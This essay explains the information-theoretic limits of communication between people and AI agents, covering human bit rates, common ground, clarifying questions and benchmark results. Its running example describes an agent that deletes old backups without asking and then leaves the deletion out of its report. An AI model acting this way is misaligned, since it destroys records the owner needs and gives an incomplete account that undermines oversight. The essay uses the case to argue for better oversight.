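# How much people and advanced AI systems can tell each other: the capacity of language, commands, gestures and richer interfaces

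## What an interface carries and how it is measured

People use interfaces to direct AI systems and to find out what those systems have done. These interfaces include typed sentences, shell commands, buttons that approve or refuse a step, gestures and, in a few laboratories, electrodes in the brain. Information passes in both directions, and each direction has limits. Information theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of telephone engineering in the 1940s, provides units for measuring those limits. Its founders left meaning out of the measure, but meaning is most of what a person wants to get across, so applying these units takes some care when the receiver is an AI system.

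Suppose the owner of a small accounting firm types ten words to an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a shell or a browser: "Find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it." The agent works for four hours. It reads logs, runs several hundred commands, finds that the disk is full, deletes the oldest backups to make room and runs the job again successfully. It then tells the owner in half a page that the disk was full and the backup now works, but it doesn't mention the deletion. The owner had never told the agent that the law requires the firm to keep seven years of records.

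An interface carries a person's intent to the system and should give the person an understanding of the system's work. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) groups the difficulties by direction: five concern what an agent must convey to its user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four affect both. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) notes that the potential for accidents from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions grows with an assistant's autonomy. Communication from the system to the person often fails because the person cannot follow the system's reasons. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) calls interpretability the most challenging problem in that direction.

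More words might not have helped. A longer request might have included the rule about old records, but only if the owner had thought of it. Even if a longer report had mentioned the deletion, the owner might have missed it among the other details. The practical question is how much information has to pass in each direction for the agent to do what the person wants and for the person to exercise oversight, which means knowing what the system is doing and why, and correcting or stopping it when necessary. The answer depends partly on how much the person can keep track of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes supervising an agent as maintaining an appropriate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information while the agent produces it.

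### Bits, entropy and capacity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, so the information it carries depends on how many others the sender could have picked. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. With M equally likely possibilities, the amount is log₂ M bits. If the firm's server holds 1,000 files and the owner knows only that one is corrupt, with each file equally likely, naming it conveys log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. This is about 10 bits, and ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates can single out one file among 1,024.

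Possibilities are seldom equally likely. Entropy, written H, is the average information in a message, given how probable each possible message was:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th message. A rare message carries a lot of information but seldom occurs. If the owner already gives one file a probability of 90 percent and spreads the remaining 10 percent evenly over the other 999, the entropy drops to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 13.29, or about 1.5 bits. Naming the file takes as many keystrokes as before but resolves much less uncertainty on average. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and highest, at log₂ M, when all M outcomes are equally likely.

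Readers can guess many of the letters in ordinary prose. Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50 percent, counting structure over stretches of up to about eight letters. One way to check such a figure is to delete letters from a text and see whether someone can restore them. The owner's request is 48 characters long, drawn from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. By Shannon's estimate it carries about 114 bits, half of what 48 random characters from that alphabet would carry. Counting structure over longer stretches can only lower that figure.

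Entropy describes the source. How much of it gets through is the mutual information between X, the thing in question, and Y, the signal that the receiver sees:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the receiver has Y. Suppose the owner thinks the new backup is equally likely to be complete or incomplete, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the agent's report ends with either "complete" or "incomplete". If that last word is always right, it carries one bit. If it is right nine times in ten, whether or not the backup is complete, it carries 0.53 bits. If the agent prints "complete" after every run, the word carries no information about the backup.

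Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Formally, the capacity per use is C = max I(X;Y), the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Multiplying it by the number of uses per second gives the capacity in bits per second. Suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes, even on a noisy line, but only at rates below capacity. Shannon's simplest case is a noiseless teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol represents five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. The actual rate depends on the source, and is zero if the operator only ever presses one key.

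A person at a keyboard is part of the channel, and experiments are needed to measure how fast people take in and give out information. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback to an AI system as two stages. The person first forms a judgement based on what they want, then expresses it through an observable signal such as a rating. Later processing cannot add information about what the person wants, so the information that reaches the system cannot exceed the capacity of the narrower stage. If that stage is judgement, a faster keyboard does not help. Cao expects judgement to be the usual bottleneck. This seems plausible and has support from cognitive science, but it is an assumption, and Cao does not measure the capacity of either stage.

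### Four uses of the word "bandwidth"

In discussions of AI interfaces, "bandwidth" can stand for any of four quantities.

| Sense | What it counts | In the ten-word request |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data rate | Stored or transmitted bits per second | 384 bits at 8 bits per character, in perhaps 12 seconds of typing |
| Capacity | The highest reliable rate, used or not | Millions of bits per second for the network link, far fewer for a typist |
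| Task-relevant information | Bits that make a difference to what the receiver does | Which job fails, and that the owner wants a repair as well as a diagnosis |
| Meaning recovered with common ground | Everything the receiver can correctly work out from the message plus shared knowledge | That the backup exists to protect client records, and which of them the firm must keep |

An interface's raw data rate and its effect on what the owner does can move in opposite directions. A video of the agent's screen over the whole four hours would have multiplied the data rate enormously, and the owner might well have missed the deletion. One more line in the report, giving the dates of the deleted backups, would have added a few hundred bits and changed what the owner did next.

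Warren Weaver's introductory essay in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) similarly separates the technical problem (how accurately the symbols arrive) from the semantic problem (how precisely they convey the desired meaning) and the effectiveness problem (whether the meaning affects conduct in the desired way). Raw rate and capacity are technical quantities. Weaver held that any limit at the technical level also limits the other two, which is hard to dispute, since nobody can interpret symbols that never arrived. But accurate arrival doesn't guarantee that the other two problems are solved. In the backup example, the agent received every character of the request intact.

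### Common ground

A few bits can convey a lot. Weaver imagined a sender with only two possible messages, the complete text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single bit selects between them, and it can stand for the whole Bible because the receiver already knows which text each signal refers to.

Suppose a firm has sixteen written emergency procedures of forty pages each, and the owner tells an AI agent which one to follow by typing its name, "rollback". If all sixteen are equally likely, the word conveys 4 bits. Sending the forty pages instead would take close to 300,000 bits, assuming 3,000 characters a page and Shannon's estimate of the redundancy of English. If the agent already has the procedures, it ends up with the same instructions either way.

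The owner relies on common ground, the knowledge that two parties share and know they share. Knowing that it is shared matters as much as sharing it. If the agent has last year's edition of the binder, the 4 bits arrive without error but select the wrong forty pages, and nothing in the signal reveals the mistake. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) states that common ground in conversation spares speakers from explaining every assumption behind a statement, and that communication suffers badly when they take it for granted and it is missing. In the mathematical terms of the previous pages, shared knowledge lowers the receiver's uncertainty before the message arrives, so a shorter message is enough, though the channel's capacity stays the same.

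*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between the initial effort of building shared representations and the effort of sending each message that uses them. Scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, which are quick to learn and safe to use under water. American Sign Language takes years to learn but can express anything a spoken language can. Training on very large amounts of text has given current language models much of the general common ground that takes a long time to build, but not specific knowledge such as an accounting firm's retention rules.

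Neither side can assume that the other has understood. Weaver noted that if Mr. Y asks "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X answers "Certainly, I do", the answer doesn't show that he did, because he may have misunderstood the question. Bansal and colleagues take from the psychologists Clark and Brennan the idea of grounding, the back-and-forth by which two parties reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other. When they apply it to agents, they deliberately limit it to agreement on goals, the state of the world and likely outcomes, and don't claim that agents understand things as people do. The user needs some way to check the agent's plans and how it has interpreted the user's goals. For the accounting firm, one question before the deletion ("Remove backups older than two years?") and a one-word answer would have been enough.

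### Tokens, activations and chains of thought

Much of the communication between people and present-day AI agents is text, as is part of an agent's own working. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary commonly has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. To produce the next token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and transforms them through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token is called an activation and represents the model's internal state at that point. From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An activation typically contains thousands of numbers, whereas a token is a single choice from the vocabulary.

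A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out as text before it answers, so a person can read it. Nobody can read activations that way. An agent's trace is the record of its written reasoning, commands, tool outputs and messages. The owner of the accounting firm read half a page, but could have searched the trace and found the command that deleted the old backups among several hundred others. The owner had no way to examine the activations.

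### Bandwidth and latency between people and machines

Dafoe and colleagues define bandwidth as the amount of information a channel can transfer per unit of time, which is the closest of the four senses above to capacity. Their spectrum of channels runs from smoke signals and maritime flags to links between servers in a data centre. Smoke signals and flags can carry a small set of basic messages but are unsuited to negotiating a complex legal agreement, while server links have far more bandwidth than human language. Speech falls between these extremes. It has much less bandwidth than a person's own sensory and cognitive experience, so speakers have to compress what they communicate. For example, "Let's carry this box into the lounge" replaces a long series of motor instructions for several people.

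High bandwidth between machines does not ensure high bandwidth between machines and people. Dafoe and colleagues review experiments in which artificial agents develop their own signals over a limited channel to solve tasks together. These codes typically lack the hallmarks of human language, such as combining simple parts into complex meanings. The reviewers conclude that much work remains on crossing the "human-machine barrier", and suggest that common ground between humans and machines may be the greatest challenge. They describe brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals into it without using muscles or senses, as an especially radical direction.

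Part of this is out of date, because they wrote in 2020, when building a useful chatbot was still an open problem. People now instruct agents in everyday sentences. The remaining barrier seems to be less a missing language than missing details about the particular firm, disk or records involved. Li repeats the 2020 framing and names brain-computer interfaces as a route to maximum bandwidth and the shortest possible delay, but also reports that few studies examine how people and AI agents establish common ground. A direct link to the brain would not have conveyed the seven-year rule either, unless the owner had thought of it.

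Latency, the delay between sending a message and receiving it, varies independently of bandwidth. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 23 minutes, so engineers cannot steer the rover directly. They send high-level guidance, and the rover navigates with some autonomy. Long delays thus leave more decisions to the machine receiving the messages. Messages reach an office agent in milliseconds, but if it works for four hours and its user checks only at the end, the user's first chance to correct anything comes four hours after the request. If the agent asked for approval at each risky step, that delay would shrink to seconds, but each request would take some of the user's attention.

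## How fast people take in and give out information

Every approval request uses some of a person's attention, and people can attend to only so much per second. Psychologists began measuring this rate in bits in the early 1950s, a few years after Shannon published his information theory. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) combined their results with records from memory contests and puzzle competitions, and estimated the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Studies of speech give figures between 13 and 39 bits per second. The estimates differ mainly because researchers made different choices about what counted as a different message and how much a listener could guess.

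### Counting the bits in typing

Zheng and Meister's main example is a skilled typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. It would be a mistake to count the keys on the keyboard and take the logarithm, because English letters are so predictable. They use an estimate that Shannon published in 1951, about 1 bit per letter. His 1948 redundancy figure implies more than 2 bits, but it covers only short stretches of text. With five letters to a word, the sum is:

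2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which amounts to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Typists rely on the text being predictable, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

The sum leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key and whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds. If an observer recorded every movement more and more finely, the entropy would keep growing and no natural figure would emerge. A task solves this problem by determining which differences matter. Two different letters change the manuscript and a millisecond doesn't, so Zheng and Meister treat the millisecond as noise. Formally, they subtract the noise from the total:

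I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here A is the person's action in the next second, and C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. For flawless work, they set the last term to zero because someone who knew the full context could predict the correct action.

They apply the same reasoning to tasks with little in common:

| Task | What the person does | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
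| Memorising binary digits | Recalls 1,467 digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Choice reaction | Presses the key that matches whichever lamp lights up | about 5 |
| Rapid arm movements | Moves back and forth between small targets | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | Studies one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements for 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck | Studies one of about 2²²⁶ orders for 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
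| Recognising objects | Identifies what is in view within half a second | 30–50 |

The cube is useful because the contestant looks first and moves afterwards, so the two phases can be timed separately. The record solve took 12.78 seconds, split fairly evenly between looking and moving. If hand speed were the main limit, looking would take far less time than moving.

Zheng and Meister reviewed existing measurements, including some from Guinness World Records. They consider many of the estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but the rates in their table span a factor of ten. This spread hardly affects their comparison of behaviour with the far higher rates of the senses, though it matters more to someone planning a working day around the number. "About 10 bits per second" is best read as between 5 and 50, and usually near the bottom of that range.

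Some mental work may be slower still. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the processes that select which information reaches the conscious mind can handle at most 3 to 4 bits per second, well below what a good typist produces. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then calculated the limit from people's accuracy. The result supports Cao's assumption that judgement, not expression, usually limits human feedback to an AI system, but only indirectly, because picking out a stimulus on a screen is different from deciding whether an agent acted well.

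### A billion bits per second coming in

The senses take in far more information than people give out. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell, a light receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. With 6 million cones, one eye has a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. They divide a round figure of 1 billion by their estimate for human behavior, 10 bits per second, and get a ratio of 100 million, which they describe as possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science.

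The ratio compares a capacity with a rate that people actually use, and it depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Zheng and Meister estimate that it carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells. Even the lower estimate is a million times the rate of typing.

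Part of the explanation is that the eye processes every part of a scene at once, whereas people seem to think deliberately about only one thing at a time. People given two competing tasks have to delay the second. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although weighing them all at once would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. If the owner of the accounting firm starts a second agent, the two agents have to share the owner's attention.

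### One spoken sentence, counted several ways

Coupé and colleagues compared recordings of speech in 17 languages and found that all of them convey about 39 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar explain that when a language's speakers produce syllables quickly, each syllable carries less information, so the information rate stays about the same. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) estimate that English conversation conveys 13 bits per second, a third of the rate Coupé and colleagues found.

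Bergey and DeDeo used a language model to estimate how well a listener who had followed the conversation could have predicted each word. For every word in a large collection of recorded conversations, the model assigned a probability p based on up to 128 tokens of earlier talk, more than half a minute's worth. The information in the word, in bits, is −log₂ p. In one fragment, "and" carried 0.8 bits (a probability of about 57 percent), and the next word, "eventually", carried 6.8 bits (less than 1 percent). Over nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, speech averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second. More than a tenth of all words carried less than half a bit.

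Coupé and colleagues' estimate of 39 bits per second does not account for much of this predictability. Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, treats 39 bits per second as the rate for the sounds of speech and 13 as the rate for the words. Zheng and Meister consider 39 too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Using a different method from Bergey and DeDeo, they also arrive at 13 bits per second, for a presentation at 160 words a minute. The two estimates match partly by chance, because Zheng and Meister assume more bits per word but a slower speaker.

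Suppose the owner of the accounting firm says the request aloud: "Find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it." At the pace of the conversations Bergey and DeDeo studied, the ten words take about three seconds.

| What counts as a different message | Calculation | Bits | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in sound that a compressed telephone signal preserves | 4,750 × 3 | 14,250 | 4,750 |
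| Any string of 48 letters and spaces, all equally likely | 48 × 4.75 | 228 | 76 |
| Speech sounds, at the average across 17 languages | 39 × 3 | 117 | 39 |
| Letters, for a reader who knows English well | 48 × 1 | 48 | 16 |
| Words, for a listener who has followed the conversation | 10 × 4.04 | 40 | 13 |
| Which of 16 equally likely jobs the owner wants done | log₂ 16 | 4 | 1.3 |

The telephone row uses the lowest rate that Xie and Alanwar give for intelligible speech. That rate also covers the owner's accent, tone of voice and any coughs. Tone can matter, because an owner who sounds alarmed may want the agent to stop and ask before acting, and a transcript would not record the alarm. The next four rows count only language, and the receiver guesses better in each successive row. The last row assumes that the agent already has a list of sixteen jobs and only needs to know which one to do.

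None of these figures contradicts another. They describe the same three seconds, and the differences lie in what the receiver already knows.

Bergey and DeDeo's figure of 13 bits per second could be too high or too low for a particular pair. A friend who can see the speaker's gestures may predict the speaker's words better than the model does, so that each word carries less information, while an inattentive listener may predict them worse. The figure is also an average for casual talk, not a limit, and individual stretches vary with a standard deviation of about 5 bits per second.

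Speakers and listeners adjust the rate of information during a conversation. Speakers stretch out surprising words and often say "um" or "uh" before them, which adds time. Listeners say "yeah" or "mhm" about every 23 seconds on average, typically after the speaker's words have become more predictable. The speech that follows tends to be less predictable. By contrast, someone reading an AI agent's finished report can only skim it, reread it or ask a question afterwards.

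### The objection about unconscious movement

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published the objection as a Comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thinking but not for movements that people control unconsciously. They think this control uses most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles.

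The dispute is partly about what to count. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a skilled cube solver, who makes only a few choices per second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, but Zheng and Meister's measure does not count these as extra information because they all serve the same choice. That seems fair for the cube but is harder to defend for someone who stumbles and stays upright, since the fast corrections determine whether that person falls. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are probably right that 10 bits per second is too low for the whole nervous system.

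The objection changes little for a person who supervises an AI agent. The owner has to read that the agent deleted the old backups, remember the seven-year rule, decide whether the deletion broke it and tell the agent what to do next. All of this is deliberate, and Sauerbrei himself called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Physical work would be an exception. A person who guides a robot's arm by hand passes on many small adjustments of force and timing without choosing each one, and the robot could use them. These adjustments show the robot how to move, but they don't tell it whether it should be doing the job or help the person understand its plan.

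Good displays can also use the fast, parallel part of vision. On a chart of disk usage over four hours, the owner might notice the deletion at a glance as a sudden drop. Working out what the drop means would still happen at the slow rate.

Every measurement of people so far has relied on hands, voices or other natural outputs, so, as Jiang points out, the data cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that people never express. Nobody has measured such a stream, and even if it exists, an implant might not be able to read it.

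### Reading, and why language suits a limited reader

People learn what an agent has done mainly by reading silently. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of silent reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. The eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 letters per second at 1 bit each. This is probably too high for ordinary reading, because it equals 336 to 540 words a minute, whereas Xie and Alanwar cite 238 words a minute for non-fiction. The calculation leaves out time spent rereading difficult lines. At 238 words a minute, the rate is about 20 bits per second, still twice that of a skilled typist.

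So the half-page report on the backup, perhaps 250 words, takes about a minute to read. Speed readers reach about 700 words a minute, but they understand less. Reading speed also doesn't measure how much the reader remembers. The memory contestants had to reproduce what they had seen, and even the champions managed only 5 to 18 bits per second.

Language itself appears to fit a reader with limited capacity. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, examined a quantity called predictive information, which is the amount a reader must use from the text so far in order to predict the rest as well as possible. It equals the mutual information between past and future symbols, and one can compute it as a sum:

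E = Σ (hₙ − h), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here hₙ is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who remembers the previous n − 1 symbols, and h is the level that this uncertainty approaches as the reader remembers more. Suppose the uncertainty about the next letter is 4 bits for a reader who remembers no previous letters, 2 bits for one who remembers one letter, and 1 bit for one who remembers two or more. Then E = (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4 bits. In a different code, the uncertainty might stay at 4 bits until the reader remembers five letters, then fall to 1 bit, which gives E = 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 bits. Both codes convey 1 bit per letter in the long run, but the second requires the reader to remember much more.

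Futrell and Hahn simulated codes for reporting three weighted coin flips in three binary symbols. Among unambiguous codes, only those that gave each coin its own symbol had the lowest predictive information. When two coins were strongly correlated, the best code merged their results into one unit, much as the word "cat" covers features that usually occur together and has no separate part for each. In further simulations, predictive information was lower when codes kept the symbols of each word next to each other, and the words of each phrase together.

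They then compared real languages with altered versions. In each of 61 languages, the words in a vocabulary list had lower predictive information than versions with scrambled sounds. In five languages, the endings and other markers that nouns take had lower predictive information than most random rearrangements, though the effect was weakest in Latin. Combinations of adjectives and nouns in 12 languages showed a similar pattern.

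This is good evidence that the structure of languages suits limited processing, but it doesn't prove that the limit produced the structure. Other accounts attribute part of the structure to learners' need to express meanings they have never heard before. The measure also gives the number of bits of past information a reader has to use, not a rate, so it cannot settle whether 10 or 39 bits per second is the better figure.

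Codes that minimise average message length, such as Huffman codes, give short strings to common messages and generally lack regular parts like words and phrases. An agent that used such a code to keep its reports as short as possible would send fewer symbols, but its user would probably understand less per minute.

### A daily budget

At 10 bits per second, a person can deliberately take in or give out 288,000 bits in eight hours (28,800 seconds), which would fit in a 36-kilobyte file. At 39 bits per second, the total is about 1.12 million bits, or 140 kilobytes. The cones of one eye could transmit either amount in less than a thousandth of a second.

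The lower budget equals 57,600 words, at five letters a word and 1 bit a letter. The higher budget doesn't represent four times as much conversation, because the 39 bits include much that a listener could have predicted. Eight hours of talk at 160 words a minute contain 76,800 words, however the bits are counted. Eight hours of reading at 238 words a minute cover about 114,000 words, or roughly 570,000 bits, which is between the two budgets.

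Reading and typing compete for the same hours, because a person who is studying a report is not composing the next instruction. In an eight-hour day, two hours of typing leave six for reading and none for thinking. These figures are upper limits, and real days fall well short of them. Zheng and Meister note that people need the full 10 bits per second only in the most demanding situations. The owner, who took twelve seconds to type 48 characters, produces about 4 bits per second, which would come to 115,200 bits in eight hours without a break.

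Common ground lets an owner do more with each bit, but the owner's total of 288,000 bits a day doesn't grow with the number of agents. If the owner divides it evenly among ten agents, each gets 28,800 bits, or 5,760 words a day, for everything the owner reads from that agent and writes to it.

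## Giving instructions in natural language

An owner who divides a day's reading and writing among ten agents has at most 5,760 words for each, so every instruction has to leave a lot out. People already instruct each other this way. The speaker has a result in mind and says only what the listener could not work out alone. The listener fills in the rest of the plan from the surroundings, the earlier conversation and general knowledge.

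In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone borrows an example of this gap-filling from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A reader learns that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks. The reader concludes that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. The reader unconsciously uses prior knowledge to make this distinction, because the sentences don't state it.

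Errors arise when the two parties fill a gap in an instruction differently. In the backup request, the agent took "fix it" to mean "make the job run again", but the owner meant "make it run again without losing records we need". The words allowed both readings. Tallinn and Ngo argue in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that an AI system acting for someone should work out the scope of a task from context and unspoken implications as well as the literal words, as people do. This is a sensible standard, but the agent can meet it only if its context includes the seven-year rule or gives it a reason to ask.

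### One request and the question that resolves it

In Freestone's example, a user tells an agent to "book me flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, some time around 7, economy". Suppose the owner of the accounting firm types this on Monday 5 October. "Next Wednesday" could be the 7th or the 14th, and 7 could be morning or evening. If the four combinations are equally likely, the agent has 2 bits of uncertainty, and a guess will be wrong three times in four.

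The value of a question is the mutual information between the user's goal and the answer. "Can you tell me more about your trip?" might get the reply "It's for work", which removes no uncertainty. "Do you mean the 14th?" removes 1 bit and leaves the time open. "Which date, and morning or evening?" removes both bits. But if the owner's calendar shows a meeting in Melbourne early on Thursday the 15th, the date is almost certainly the 14th, and the agent only needs to ask "7 in the morning or 7 in the evening?"

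*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its next action. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the information a question gains as a training reward. They measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed language model gives to the correct answer. If the probability rises from one in four to near certainty, the question has gained about 2 bits. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model also learns when not to ask. In their experiments, models that were only prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

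*Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 underspecified software tasks, warns that unnecessary questions can also waste the user's effort without improving the result, and fill the model's context with irrelevant answers.

### How well agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2026), tested whether agents notice what they haven't been told. The team took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Some details were missing, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Others were ambiguous, such as which countries count as the Middle East, or contradicted each other. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that gave a missing detail only when asked specifically about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

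The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

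These drops overstate how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent that closed three gaps out of four still failed. A human colleague would also have volunteered more information than the simulated one did. The share of gaps that agents closed is more informative, and on the programming tasks no model closed more than 37 percent. The GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 36 percent of its questions addressed a gap. All four models now have successors, and the team also showed that a smaller model improves at this skill with training.

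In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the gaps in a database task when it had only the task's description, and 61 percent when it could explore the database. Much of what an instruction lacks becomes visible only after the work has begun, which may limit how much an owner can fix by writing a longer request.

In everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's research. This finding covers only how often the agent asks, and Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that many questions are not about what matters.

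### Solving puzzles from words alone

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) measured how well language conveys instructions when the listener cannot ask questions. They used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, a solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

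The researchers split this job between two people. A describer saw the example pairs and wrote down what to expect in the input, how large the output should be and what to do. A builder saw the description and a new grid, but none of the examples, and had to draw the answer. After submitting a description, the describer had to draw the answer too, and the researchers threw out the description if he or she failed. The resulting collection, from 323 participants, is called LARC (Language-complete ARC).

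For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88 percent, at least one description enabled a builder to draw the correct answer, which shows that English can express nearly all of these rules. But builders succeeded in only about half of their attempts. That rate is closer to what a person can expect from writing one description for one stranger, though it may be somewhat low because the procedure sent extra attempts to puzzles where the results were still unclear.

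Acquaviva and colleagues then labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions to see how they differed from computer programs. Programs consist mostly of commands, but the descriptions used direct commands, such as "fill each enclosed hole with yellow", only about as often as framing phrases or validation phrases. Framing phrases told the builder what to look for, which narrowed down the many concepts the builder might apply. Validation phrases let the builder check the result, for example by mentioning that all the blue boxes should end up touching. Describers also repeated steps in different words in case the first wording had misled someone.

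When an agent can't ask a clarifying question, validation partly substitutes for one. The owner of the accounting firm could have added "Afterwards we should still have seven years of records." That sentence would have ruled out the deletion, even though it doesn't explain how to repair anything.

Software of the time could not use such phrases. Acquaviva and colleagues built a special-purpose programming language with 103 basic operations and searched it for programs that matched the descriptions. Their best system solved 22 of 183 test puzzles when given both words and examples, and no version solved more than one from words alone. They blamed this partly on methods that treat every phrase as a command. In a later trial, GPT-4 solved 109 of the 354 puzzles using words, examples or both. These machine results are now outdated, but the findings about people still hold.

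### What speaks for language

Tallinn and Ngo point out that ordinary software offers a fixed set of functions, with a control for each. No fixed set of controls can cover everything a general system might do, but people can describe a new task in a new sentence. Freestone, although a critic, agrees that listeners can understand sentences they have never heard because they know the words and the rules for combining them.

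*Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* compares language with numerical rewards and labels for the correct action, which developers use to train AI systems. Neither lets a user express an abstract wish. If the owner gave the backup job a thumbs-down, the agent would receive at most one bit of information and would not learn that the deletion was the mistake. Language also works in both directions, so the agent can use it to ask its question about the flight.

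People also don't have to learn a special language to give instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved a verifiable success, such as passing tests, 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

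Knowledge of the subject mattered more than programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. A prompt from a novice typically led to five actions, and one from an expert led to twelve. Novices had verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people at the intermediate level or above. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells the product and one of its models rated both expertise and success from the transcripts. The pattern still fits the account of instructions above, because an expert knows which gaps the agent would fill wrongly and covers those in the prompt.

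### Ambiguous orders

Freestone's first argument against language is that it evolved among people whose interests only partly agreed, so it has room for vagueness, irony and deception as well as honest information. In a programming language, by contrast, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to supply everything the machine needs.

Armies have spent centuries trying to make ordinary language safe for orders. They use phonetic alphabets, standard formats and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. Orders still go wrong, and Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, a disaster that followed from a vague order. Commanders also rely on unstated intentions, such as avoiding casualties, which the receiver cannot get from the words. Freestone concludes that natural language will not become a better medium for instructions as AI models improve.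 He would restrict agents to low-stakes work, bar them from issuing orders and have them "back brief" the user by restating the user's intent in their own words before acting.

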